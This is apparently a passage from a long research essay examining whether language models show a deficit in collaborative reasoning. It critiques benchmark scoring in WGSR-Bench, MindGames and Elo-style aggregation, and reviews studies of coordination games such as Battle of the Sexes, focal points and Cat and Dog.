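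That conclusion depends on what the prompt contained. The prompt told agents to ask their partner a specific question, list the facts from both views and recompute the answer before accepting it. An agent following these instructions no longer has to work out that its partner knows something it doesn't, which is a central part of collaborative reasoning. A vaguer prompt, such as "think about what your partner can see", would better test whether agents already had the ability.

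The definition also has to specify whether the deficit belongs to the model or to the larger system. Harding and Sharadin treat the prompt and the surrounding program as conditions of the test, not as parts of the model. Van Duijn and colleagues note that an ability missing from a bare model may appear in the larger system. If a program assigns every agent its role, the system may work well even though the model could not have divided up the work itself.

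### Three hard cases

A model that names the best coalition when asked but does not propose it in play may be failing to act on what it knows. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) found this kind of failure in rock-paper-scissors, where models could predict that an opponent would keep playing rock but still failed to settle on paper. In a coalition game, such a failure counts as a deficit under the definition if the model is trying to win and has clear instructions, because reaching a joint result includes acting on what one knows about the partner.

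But the "best" coalition may be best for other players. In the game above, C could correctly identify A and B as the most valuable pair, but it would be foolish to propose a coalition that leaves it out. Researchers therefore have to check that the coalition a model names is also in its interest as a player.

A model that coordinates only with copies of itself has a different problem. In the Battle of the Sexes, two copies may both choose the boxing match because both tend to pick the option listed first in the prompt. They succeed without reasoning about each other, so good results in self-play don't show that a model can reason collaboratively.

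Bad results in self-play can also mislead. In Escape Room, two copies that always make the same choice can never take different roles. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) reports that models that do well alone do worse with a copy of themselves. This finding is relevant to premise 4 but can't show how the models would do with a different partner. Testing that requires cross-play with several partners that have succeeded with others. If a model fails with all of them, the problem is probably in the model.

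Finally, two competent people may fail because they aren't allowed to speak. Two generous strangers in Escape Room may both want the largest total but have no way to agree on who pulls the lever. The best they can do is each toss a coin. Half the time they take different roles and get a total of 9, and otherwise they lose a total of 2, so their average total is 3.5.

One person controlling both players would get 9 every time. The silent pair scores 5.5 points less than that solo baseline without making any mistakes, so scoring below the baseline doesn't by itself show a deficit. It is fairer to compare a pair's score with the best result the rules allow.

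### Rival explanations

Six rival explanations could account for a low score on coalition tasks or a loss in joint work. Each makes at least one prediction that differs from what a deficit would lead us to expect:

| Explanation | If it is right | If models have a deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The gap closes when human markers regrade the same answers without knowing the category | The gap remains |
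| Difficulty | The gap closes when researchers compare only questions that people find equally hard | The gap remains |
| Individual reasoning | One model with all the information and control does as badly as the team | One model does clearly better than the team |
| Wargame knowledge | The gap closes when the same problems are about towns and waterworks | The gap appears in the new setting too |
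| Unwillingness | A reward for helping brings the team close to the solo baseline | A reward changes little |
| Interaction rules | Capable people fail as often under the same rules | People succeed where models fail |

Several of these explanations may be partly true, and some of the tests are ambiguous. For example, a reward for helping also tells the model what the researchers want, so an improvement may be due to the clearer instruction. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) used a more direct method in a game where agents need information from one another and lose nothing by sharing it. They had a program take over either the asking or the answering to see which one was failing. Some models were good at asking but often failed to send what others requested, which is evidence against premise 4 wherever agents have to share information.

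The written questions in *WGSR-Bench* involve no actual partner, so unwillingness and interaction rules can hardly explain its result. But for the same reason, the result can't directly show a deficit as defined here. It could at most show that models are bad at reasoning about collaboration in written questions.

### Whether the cause matters

These distinctions may not matter to people who rely on a team of agents. If the agents running a warehouse keep failing to pass on information, the orders go out late whether the cause is a missing ability, a disposition or a badly written prompt. Riemer and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should measure how well models adapt to partners, because a correct prediction about a partner is of little use if it doesn't affect what the model does.

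The distinction between competence and performance can also become an excuse. After any failure, a defender of the model can keep asking for another prompt, more time or a different format. The case of Nim suggests that if models still fail with clear instructions, ample time and a format in which they handle equally complex solo tasks, the defender must show that the ability exists.

These are good reasons to take a persistent failure seriously, but they support only the claim that a particular team fails under particular conditions. Fixing the failure, or predicting what will happen under other conditions, requires knowing its cause. Yadav and colleagues found that explicit instructions helped models that were bad at carrying out the task, while a small bonus for sharing helped those that withheld information. A company that mistakes withholding for a missing ability might wait for a better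 model when it only needed to change the incentives. The argument from practical importance also requires a test that resembles practice, and writing an answer about a recorded battle is very different from practice.

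## Whether scores on different kinds of game can be compared

Inferring a deficit from the scores in *WGSR-Bench* assumes that a point means the same thing in every category, which may not be true for several reasons.

### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its authors could have asked, and a different selection would give a somewhat different score. An even split of the 364 planning questions in *WGSR-Bench* would put 91 in each category. On a test with only right and wrong answers, the usual 95% interval around a score p on n questions is

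$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

GPT-4.1's score of 61.2 on coalition coordination has a margin of error of 10 points either way. If only 40 of the questions were about coalitions, the margin would be 15 points.

These figures are upper limits, because *WGSR-Bench* gives partial marks, which usually vary less than all-or-nothing ones. If the marks had a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval with 91 questions would extend about 4 points either way. Under any of these assumptions, chance can't explain a 33-point gap to elite players.

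Differences between categories are much smaller, and each is subject to the error in two scores. GPT-4.1 scored 3.0 points higher on coalition questions than on non-cooperative ones. The margin of error on that difference is about 6 points if the standard deviation is 20, and about 14 if the marks are all-or-nothing, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Claude 3.7 scored 10.9 points lower on coalition questions than on non-cooperative ones, which is unlikely to be due to chance unless the standard deviation is above 37. Claude's drop may well be real, but it is the largest of twelve such differences (coalition questions against three other categories, for each of four models), and the largest of twelve would look large even if all of them were due to chance.

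Other parts of the benchmark may use even smaller samples. On the multiple-choice questions about complex situations, the part of map reading where people led the models by the most, the four models scored 8.3%, 12.5%, 29.2% and 37.5%. These percentages match 2, 3, 7 and 9 right answers out of 24. If there were only 24 questions, the best model's score has a margin of error of 19 points either way, and it beat the next model by two questions.

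### Guessing

Someone who knows none of the answers to a multiple-choice test still gets some of them right. If a player knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest from m options, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/m. Solving for k gives

$$k = \frac{s - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

where s is the raw score. A score of 60% on questions with two options corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers, while 60% on questions with five options corresponds to knowing 50%. Two categories can therefore have identical scores even though the player knows far more about one of them.

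*WGSR-Bench* doesn't give the number of options in its multiple-choice questions, so readers can't correct the scores for guessing. Written plans get at least 1 out of 5 on each quality, and the paper doesn't explain whether a plan with all 1s scores 0 or 20 on the final scale. A category with more multiple-choice questions could therefore have a higher or lower floor than the others.

### Difficulty

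Coalition problems also tend to be bigger. Three players can sort themselves into groups in 5 ways, six players in 203 ways and ten players in 115,975. Calculating a Shapley value by listing every order in which the players could join means listing 6 orders for three players and 120 for five.

Models score lower on longer questions even when no single step is harder. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 10 steps without a mistake 82% of the time, but 50 steps only 36% of the time. If the adversarial questions on a test took 10 steps and the coalition questions took 50, this model would appear to have a coalition deficit of about 45 points.

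*WGSR-Bench* grades difficulty by both the size of a question and the coordination it requires. Its planning questions range from tactical decisions of 3 to 6 steps to campaigns of 150 to 250 steps, with a few hundred to 3,000 possible actions at each step. It also grades questions by mental load, and those at the "extreme" end require long chains of reasoning to coordinate several agents under incomplete information.

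Human scores are a rough check on difficulty. Average players scored 43.2 on coalition questions and between 42.8 and 46.5 on the others, so people didn't find the coalition questions much harder. This suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation for models' poor scores, but it still could be, because some tasks that are easy for people, such as seeing where ten units are on a map, are hard for models.

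A better check is to pair each coalition question with a question from another kind of game that has the same number of players, steps and sums. Researchers can also change one of these at a time, for example by setting the same problem with three, four and five players. If scores fall equally fast in both kinds of game as players are added, the fall is due to the size of the problem.

### Low scores and large gaps

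If models score 40 on a set of questions and people score 45, the models' score is low but the gap is small. If models score 75 and people score 99, the score is respectable but the gap is large. A deficit peculiar to coalitions requires a further comparison, in which models fall further behind people on coalition questions than on other questions:

$$D = (H_{\text{coalition}} - M_{\text{coalition}}) - (H_{\text{other}} - M_{\text{other}})$$

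Here H is the human score, M is the model's score, and "other" is the average of the remaining three categories. A positive D means that the model does worse on coalition questions, relative to people, than on the rest. The published scores give these values:

| Model | D against elite players | D against experts | D against average players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +0.8 | −3.4 | −2.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | +11.3 | +7.1 | +8.1 |
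| Qwen 2.5 VL | +4.6 | +0.4 | +1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | −0.6 | −4.8 | −3.8 |
| Average | +4.0 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

Only Claude 3.7 has a large positive value in every column. On average, the models fall 4 points further behind elite players on coalition questions, but no further behind experts.

Points may not be the best unit, however, because they are harder to gain near the top of a scale. Elite players lost 5.8 points out of 100 on coalition questions and GPT-4.1 lost 38.8, or 6.7 times as many. The same ratio is 4.9 for non-cooperative games, 6.0 for incomplete information and 5.1 for sequential games. Measured this way, coalition coordination is GPT-4.1's worst category relative to elite players. Neither measure is wrong, so a finding that depends on which one is used is weak.

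Another problem with the elite baseline is that elite players know the wargame extremely well. They scored 51.0 points more than average players on coalition questions and 47.3 to 48.7 points more in the other categories. Because their lead is nearly the same in every category, most of it probably comes from knowing the terrain, the weapons and the usual tactics rather than from being better at working with others. Only about 3 points are specific to coalition questions, and some of those could also come from knowledge, such as how long a tank takes to reach the infantry it is supporting.

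A model that scores below elite players may therefore lack their knowledge of the wargame, their skill at coordination, or both. Testing two more groups would help separate these explanations: people who work well in teams but are new to wargames, and strong wargamers with little experience of teamwork.

### When the answer key is a judgement

Some games have no stable outcome, such as the one in which A, B and C divide 100. If a test asks which coalition should form in such a game, its answer key reflects the judgement of whoever wrote it.

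Suppose that 20 of 91 coalition questions are like this, and that a flawless reasoner agrees with the key on half of them. If the marker accepts only the key's answer, the flawless reasoner loses 10 questions, or 11 percentage points, which is about as large as Claude 3.7's value of D against elite players. People who trained in the same tradition as the key's author would lose fewer points, so the key could also widen the human lead.

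*WGSR-Bench* reduces this risk by accepting plans that differ from the reference answer, but only if the marking model can recognise a good plan that the reference answer doesn't contain. The team says GPT-4.1's answers may take a different approach and still follow accepted strategic principles. The risk is also smaller if the coalition questions are about units on the same side, because those units have nothing to divide.

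Test writers can avoid the problem by asking whether the core is empty or by naming the solution concept in the question. They can also accept any answer that passes a stated test, such as Nash stability, or have models play the game to the end and score them by its rules.

### What wins measured in the MindGames competition

Playing games to the end also creates measurement problems. In *MINDGAMES*, Wang, Thöni, Kempinski and colleagues (2026) audited the results of a 2025 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, in which 944 agents from 76 teams played 29,571 games in four environments. Most of the audit's error figures come from the 4,264 games of the final stage, when teams could no longer change their agents.

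| Game | What the players do | Final-stage games with an error | What happens after an invalid move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | Two players secretly divide 20 units among three battlefields | 8.5% | Two in a row lose the game |
| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | Three players talk, then each cooperates with or defects against each of the others | 0% | The program replaces it with "cooperate" |
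| Codenames | In each team of two, one player gives a one-word clue to the words the other should pick | 38.6% | An illegal clue ends the game |
| Secret Mafia | Two secret mafia members try to eliminate the other four players, who vote to expel suspects | 50.3% | The program corrects some errors, but two serious ones in a row eliminate the player |

Error rates differ between the games partly because the rules for invalid moves differ. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no recorded errors because the program counts every unreadable move as cooperation, so an agent that produced nonsense would appear very cooperative.

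In Secret Mafia, success depended heavily on other players' mistakes. The top agent in the division for small open models made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while at least one other player made an error in 129 of them. In 61 games, another player's error led to a forfeit. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the usual 8 to 12. An agent could rise in the rankings by making legal moves while others dropped out, whether or not it could tell who was lying. A few agents made many of the errors, including the fifth-place agent, which made errors in 111 of its 132 games.

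The organisers call this an error-survival confound. They consider the rankings in Colonel Blotto and the Prisoner's Dilemma fairly easy to interpret. They think the Codenames rankings reflect a mixture of strategy and rule-following, and the Secret Mafia rankings mainly reflect who survived other players' errors. They suggest that other competitions treat it as a warning sign if more than about 30% of games contain an error and the typical failed game ends before half its expected length.

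That test can miss problems with individual agents. Colonel Blotto passes it easily, yet the agent in fourth place among the small models won 73 of its 183 games (39.9%), and 71 of those wins were forfeits by its opponents. It won only about 2 of the 112 games that both players finished.

Errors also affect what the cooperative games measure. Every recorded error in Codenames was an illegal clue, such as one that gives away a word on the board. A pair can lose because one partner broke a rule, even if the two understand each other.

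The Prisoner's Dilemma had no forfeits and can rank agents reliably, but a high rank in it is poor evidence of cooperation because the game can reward defection. Two players who cooperate with each other get 3 points each, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. At the end, whoever has the most points gets a reward of +1 and everyone else gets −1. If all three players cooperate throughout, they tie and all win. But if one player defects in the last round while the others still cooperate, that player wins alone. One team told its agent to build trust by cooperating early and then defect.

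Win rates also have different chance levels. Equally good players each win half the time in a two-player game without draws, but a third of the time in a three-player game with a single winner. Similar win rates can also earn different ranks. Among the small models, 48.1% earned third place out of five in Colonel Blotto, while 47.5% earned second place in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Win rates can vary by role as well. One team found that successive versions of its Secret Mafia agent won 88–96% of games as mafia but only 16–60% on the villagers' side.

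To reduce these problems, the organisers released a fixed set of opponents that did well and made relatively few errors. A new agent plays 198 games against them, with balanced roles. The results include both sides' errors. This makes it easier to see why an agent won. But the opponents are all small models from 2025, so beating them doesn't show how an agent would do against stronger players.

### Putting different games on one scale

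Recent work combines results from games with different scoring systems by considering only who beats whom. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to rate 39 models on 147,015 games of ten kinds, including chess, poker, bargaining and two team games.

They first reduce each result to a win, a draw or a loss, so it no longer matters that poker is about chips and Dots and Boxes is about boxes. They then fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player i a strength γ and predicts that

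$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

Beating a strong model raises a rating more than beating a weak one. Each result has a weight of one divided by the number of results for that kind of game, so bargaining, with 28,326 results, has the same total influence as chess, with 8,838. The researchers then convert the models' strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

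This method accounts for incompatible scoring systems, unequal numbers of games and unequal opponents, and it also provides error estimates. The 95% interval for an overall rating is about 14 points wide on average, and only 11 of the 38 adjacent pairs in the ranking are clearly separated.

Elo ratings can't show that all models are bad at something. *The Token Games* (2026), which rates models on puzzle duels, points out that these ratings are meaningful only relative to each other. Adding 100 to every rating would not change any prediction of who would win. If all 39 models were terrible negotiators, the bargaining ratings could look exactly as they do now. The claim about collaborative reasoning covers language models in general, so it needs an outside standard, such as human players or a program of known strength in the same pool.

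A rating point in one game doesn't represent the same amount of skill as a point in another. The best and worst models are 1,648 points apart at chess but only 317 apart at bargaining. The smaller gap doesn't mean the models are nearly equal as negotiators, because luck and draws also narrow the gaps between ratings. Of the 22 bargaining games between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 12 were draws.

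A model can also have a high overall rating despite failing completely at one game. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest overall rating but ranks last of 39 models at Dots and Boxes. If one game in a set of ten were a coalition game, a model could fail at it and still rank first overall.

Even the overall ratings depend on the program that presents the game to the model. After the researchers updated that program for eight models, the models' ratings rose by 21 to 101 points, although the pool of opponents had also changed.

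The separate ratings for each game are more useful for studying collaboration, because they show how a model's standing changes from one activity to another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranks 6th at bargaining but 35th at the Coin Game, where teammates have to collect the right coins without talking. Compared with other models, it seems better at agreeing on terms than at coordinating silently. But both members of a team are copies of the same model, so the Coin Game results come only from self-play. None of the ten games lets three or more independent players choose whom to join, so the ratings don't cover coalition formation. Plomecka and colleagues list games with several parties and mixed motives as future work.

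### A fair comparison

A fair test would keep the payoffs, length and wording as similar as possible and change only whether the player needs to act jointly with others. The game with A, B and C can be adapted for this. With a total of 120, its only stable division is 50 for A, 40 for B and 30 for C. The same sum fits three different stories:

- **Alone:** A manager divides 120 among three accounts. A and B must hold at least 90 between them, A and C at least 80, and B and C at least 70.
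- **Against an enemy:** A commander divides 120 soldiers among three posts. The enemy can send 90 against A and B, 80 against A and C, or 70 against B and C, and will attack any pair of posts that it outnumbers.
- **With partners:** Three players divide 120. A and B could leave and earn 90, A and C could earn 80, and B and C could earn 70. The task is to propose a division that no pair would gain by leaving.

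All three versions have the same answer and need the same arithmetic. The first gives the model the conditions directly, while in the other two it has to work them out from what an enemy or partners could do. A model that fails all three probably has trouble with the arithmetic. One that solves the first but fails the other two has trouble reasoning about other players in general. Only a model that solves the version with an enemy but fails the one with partners fits the conclusion *WGSR-Bench* draws.

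Researchers can generate as many of these problems as they need. Any three pair values work if the total is half their sum and no pair value is larger than the other two combined. A test needs fewer questions if each version uses the same numbers. It would need about 350 unrelated questions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 60%, but about 155 matched pairs would be enough if the model got one question right and the other wrong in a fifth of them.

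The written problems test only reasoning. An experiment could also test action by having the model propose its division to two programs that refuse any offer a pair could improve on. The programs never make invalid moves, so the model could not win or lose because of a partner's mistake. If people without wargame training took the same tests, D would show whether models trail them by more with partners than with enemies.

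## Whether the gap appears in other coordination games

If language models reason worse with partners than against opponents, the weakness should also appear in games unrelated to war. Coordination games are a good test because players succeed only if their choices fit together, but they don't have to form a coalition. Researchers have tested models on these games since 2023, and the results depend heavily on the game.

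### Early results

In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had pairs of models bargain for up to ten rounds, with each model seeing only its own payoffs. They reported that cooperative bargaining was the hardest task and that the models had particular trouble finding gains for both sides. When different models bargained over a single issue, four of the five reached agreement more often if they wanted the same thing than if they wanted opposite things, but they still failed to agree in 35–50% of the games where they wanted the same thing. In other games, each side cared more about a different issue, so both could gain from a trade. When the five models played these games against copies of themselves and reached agreement, they averaged only 0.52 to 0.56, on a scale where splitting everything evenly gives 0.5.

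*MAgIC* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported coordination scores between 4.8 and 66.7 out of 100 in a game where three airlines divide an airport fee. These scores understate how often the models reached a deal, because they count only deals that the tested model proposed. Cohere's model was part of a deal in 15 of its 21 games, but it scored 4.8 because it proposed only one of those deals.

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) reports the nearest parallel to the *WGSR-Bench* conclusion. Five models played 1,224 ten-round games with two options per player. GPT-4, the best of the five, scored 87% of the maximum in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, but 80% in a family of games that includes the Battle of the Sexes. Part of that difference may come from how scores are measured. In the study's Battle of the Sexes,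 a player gets 10 points when both choose its favourite and 7 when both choose the other's, so two players who take turns perfectly get only 85% of the maximum. GPT-4 also did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma mostly by defecting. After a partner defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even though the partner cooperated in all the remaining rounds.

People who play the Battle of the Sexes repeatedly often take turns. When GPT-4 played with a program that alternated, it kept choosing its own preferred option, and the two matched in only 5 of 10 rounds. GPT-4 could recognise the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the program's choices, it did so correctly from round 5 onwards. They then had GPT-4 predict the other player's choice before making its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. With this prompt, GPT-4 matched the alternating program in 8 of 10 rounds, and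 two copies of GPT-4 matched in all 10, up from 6 without it. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played with the prompted version earned about 0.74 points more per round than those who played with the ordinary one. The prompt made no clear difference to people's scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Collaborative reasoning includes predicting the partner's move and then acting on that prediction, so the prompt supplied part of the reasoning. But GPT-4 still had to work out on its own that it should take turns, which suggests that it had much of the ability and wasn't using it.

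### One round and no messages

Ten rounds give a model time to learn a partner's habits, but *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in games with only one round and no messages. In each game, the players are copies of one model. Each copy is told that the others run the same model, is shown the payoffs, and has to maximise its own reward. Two of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, are commercial and run on their makers' servers. The other 11 are small open-weight models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, that anyone can download.

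The score compares the players' total payoff, a, with the total in a Nash equilibrium, N:

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a-N}{O-N} & \text{if } a \ge N \\[2ex] \dfrac{a-N}{N-W} & \text{if } a < N \end{cases}$$

O is the best possible total and W is the worst, so a score of 1 is perfect, 0 matches the equilibrium, and −1 is as bad as possible. If a game has several equilibria in which all players behave alike, N is the total in the worst of them.

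For example, suppose that in the Battle of the Sexes each player gets 3 for meeting at its own favourite event, 2 for meeting at the other's favourite, and 0 for an evening apart. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each chooses its own favourite with probability 3/5. They meet 48% of the time and earn a combined 2.4 on average. A pair that always meets earns a combined 5 and scores 1, while a pair in which both insist on their favourites never meets and scores −1. Two players who toss coins score 0.04. A pair can therefore score about zero without any insight, and stubbornness alone can produce a very negative score.

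In the two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best possible total in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four kinds, and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Battle of the Sexes and a game about paying for a shared benefit. The open-weight models' averages over all the games were much lower, at no more than 0.54, but they were above zero at every number of actions from two to ten, with one exception.

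The open-weight models did worst when the two players needed to choose different actions. Several scored below −0.5, which means both copies usually made the same choice. Sinishaw and colleagues point out that knowing the partner is identical helps two copies match but gives them no way to take different roles, as Escape Room requires. The commercial models did much better at these games, possibly because the copies play as Player 1 and Player 2, and a model that sees its number could use it to choose a role.

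The team games have four to six players in two teams. With two actions, eight of the 11 open-weight models scored below the equilibrium in three of the six kinds of game, including the one in which both teams gain by making similar choices. All 11 scored above it in a game that rewards both teams only if enough members of each choose a certain action. With three actions, nearly every model scored below the equilibrium in nearly every game. In the game that rewards similar choices, Gemma 4 e4B, one of the two best models, fell from 0.13 with two actions to −0.12 with three.

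Extra actions made little difference with two players, possibly because each had fewer combinations to consider than a player in a team does. Three teammates can split between two actions in 4 ways and among three actions in 10, if only the number choosing each action matters.

The team games differed from the two-player games in more than group size. The researchers left out both commercial models, which had done best with one partner, because of the cost. Some of the team games also lower a player's own payoff for effort that benefits everyone, so a low score may come from selfishness. This study is good evidence that small models coordinate badly in teams when they can't communicate, but it doesn't show whether the strongest models do too.

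### Choosing what others will choose

In some coordination games, the payoffs give a player no reason to prefer one option over another. Suppose two strangers win a prize if they separately name the same number between 1 and 100. People tend to choose 1, 50 or 100 because those numbers stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question came with one of three instructions: pick any answer, guess what another person would pick, or try to coordinate with another person. If n players choose among m options and $m_j$ of them choose option j, the chance that two players drawn at random made the same choice is

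$$CI = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The researchers multiply the chance that two random players match by the number of options, so that random choice scores about 1 however many options there are. For example, if there are five options, and six of ten players choose the same one while the other four all choose another, two random players match 47% of the time and the score is 2.3.

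The main analysis used seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. Under the first instruction, the models agreed with one another more than people did. This is weak evidence about coordination, because nobody was trying to coordinate, and models that learned from similar text may tend to give similar answers. The models' lead shrank under the other two instructions, where reasoning about others matters. They still did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions.

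The largest gaps were on three of the 14 Nottingham questions. People often chose an answer with a shared cultural meaning, while the models favoured options that were central in some way. When prompted to choose the option most culturally relevant to people, the models matched or beat the human scores on both sets. Prompting them to choose the option most salient to people made little difference, as did a separate prompt listing the features that make an option stand out.

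So the models knew which answers had cultural meaning but used that knowledge only when a prompt pointed them to it. People use such knowledge without a hint, so the models had a weakness in the original test in judging what others would find obvious. That is a narrower problem than being unable to reason about others at all.

More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B wrote longer justifications at higher reasoning settings, then often chose the first option in the list. Since the researchers had shuffled the list, another player had no reason to choose the same option.

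The same study includes a game with some conflict, the Bargaining Table. Two players separately assign each disk on a board to one player or the other. If they agree about a disk, its owner gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. Claiming every disk will therefore cause many disagreements, but claiming none may give too much away.

The researchers matched the models' choices with recorded choices from university students. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-oss-20B and the larger GPT-oss-120B both averaged 28.5 points, but the smaller model's human partners averaged 18.8 and the larger model's averaged 32.0. The larger model avoided quarrels about as well as a program that gives each disk to the nearest player. In this game, a model with no chance to talk reached a division that worked well for both sides, which is hard to explain if models are generally unable to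 coordinate.

### Groups that adjust to feedback

Tasks with more rounds and more players test a different skill, which is adjusting to a group without everyone adjusting at once. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) used a game in which each player submits a number and the group tries to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. Players don't see one another's numbers. After each round, they all learn either whether the total is too high or too low, or exactly how far off it is. The game ends when the group hits the target or after 15 rounds.

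Suppose three players submit 20 each and learn that the total is 30 too high. If each subtracts 30, the new total is 60 too low. The group will hit the target if each subtracts 10, or if one subtracts 30 and the others repeat their numbers, but the players can't discuss which to do.

The human data came from an earlier experiment with groups of 2 to 17. The model groups had the same sizes and targets. This table shows the average number of rounds, counting an unsolved game as 15. Each row gives the fastest and slowest of the seven combinations of model and prompt.

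| Group size | Feedback | People | Fastest models | Slowest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Exact error | 4.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| 2–3 | Too high or too low | 9.3 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| 4–7 | Exact error | 8.7 | 8.1 | 15.0 |
| 4–7 | Too high or too low | 10.8 | 7.6 | 12.5 |
| 10–17 | Exact error | 11.1 | 11.6 | 15.0 |
| 10–17 | Too high or too low | 12.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

In groups of two or three with the vaguer feedback, every combination was faster than people. People clearly beat all seven combinations only in the smallest groups with exact feedback. Comparing people with the fastest of seven combinations favors the models, and the figures for the largest groups come from only four sessions. Even so, the table doesn't show models consistently losing to people, though it does show that people use exact feedback much better. Learning the exact error helped the smallest human groups finish five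 rounds sooner, while it slowed most of the model groups.

Part of the reason is that the models overreact. Averaged over the conditions with exact feedback, human groups corrected about 77% of the error in the next round, and model groups about 139%. If the total is 100 too high, a group that always corrects 77% will be 23 too high after one round and about 1 too high after three. A group that corrects 139% will be 39 too low, then 15 too high, then 6 too low. The actual groups were less regular, but the graphs of the models' games also show totals swinging above and below the target.

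In the largest groups with exact feedback, 19% of people also simplified the problem by keeping the same number for an entire game, which left fewer players to adjust. None of the models did this. People got faster with each game, by about 0.6 rounds with exact feedback and 0.9 with vaguer feedback, while most model groups barely improved.

Mixing different models didn't solve the problem. With exact feedback, mixed groups of two or three needed 13.8 rounds on average, more than any single-model group. The swings therefore can't be due only to identical copies responding alike.

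These results come closest to showing a real deficit in collaborative reasoning, because the arithmetic is easy and the hard part is allowing for what others will do. But the models tested, which include DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are all old by the standards of late 2026. With exact feedback, asking DeepSeek-V3 to reason step by step cut its average in the smallest groups from 8.5 rounds to 5.4, so models trained to reason before they answer might do better still.

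### Similar at coordinating, far apart on cooperation

Most of these studies use a few models, so their results may depend on which models were chosen. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, with nearly 52,000 trials. The models played against copies of themselves, other models and simple programs.

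Coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. Their standard deviation was only 6% of their average, the smallest spread of any ability that Affonso highlights. The models therefore score similarly, which counts against the idea that one or two unusually weak models produce the problem. But without human scores for the same games, we can't tell whether these scores are good or poor.

Models differed widely in how often they cooperated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size or generation did. The four larger Claude models cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%.

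The rates also changed from one generation to the next. OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's models did not all become less cooperative, since the larger GPT-5.4 had a rate of 48.4%.

Even models with similar cooperation rates differed in when they cooperated. In ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when the partner could no longer punish a defection. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 but never in round 10. People typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round.

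If a test of "collaboration" actually measures cooperation, its result will depend on which models the researchers chose. GPT-5 Nano would look incapable of working with anyone, and Claude Opus 4.6 would look like a better partner than most people. Both results would mostly reflect how inclined the model is to cooperate rather than how well it can coordinate.

### Cat and Dog

The studies so far mostly use familiar kinds of partner: copies of the same model, simple programs or people. A harder test is to coordinate with an unfamiliar partner on the first attempt, which researchers call zero-shot coordination. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with some of the newest models.

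Their main example is a game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees an animal, which is either a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a wall and can't see it. Alice moves first and has four options:

- turn on a light on Bob's side, which is free
- leave the light off, which is also free
- remove the wall, which costs the pair 5 points
- quit, which earns the pair 1 point and ends the game.

If Alice doesn't quit, Bob moves next. He can guess the animal, which earns the pair 10 points if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong, or he can quit for half a point.

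If Alice and Bob had agreed beforehand that "on" means cat, they would earn 10 every time. But they have had no chance to agree, and "on means dog" would work equally well. If Bob interprets the light as Alice intended with probability p, their average result is

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

Removing the wall lets Bob see the animal, so the pair is certain to get 10 − 5 = 5. Using the light is better only if p is above 75%. For two strangers with no reason to prefer either meaning, p is 50% and using the light yields zero on average, so Alice should remove the wall.

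Many models use the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that nothing favoured either meaning but then decided that "on" usually means the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally means a dog. Some models did worse and turned the light on for both animals, so Bob couldn't use it to tell them apart.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for the cat and could therefore coordinate with itself, but the habit was no help with other partners. Hayler and colleagues also paired four models in every combination. These are the average scores from five games per pairing:

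| Alice | Bob: Grok 4.5 | Bob: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Bob: DeepSeek V3.2 | Bob: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
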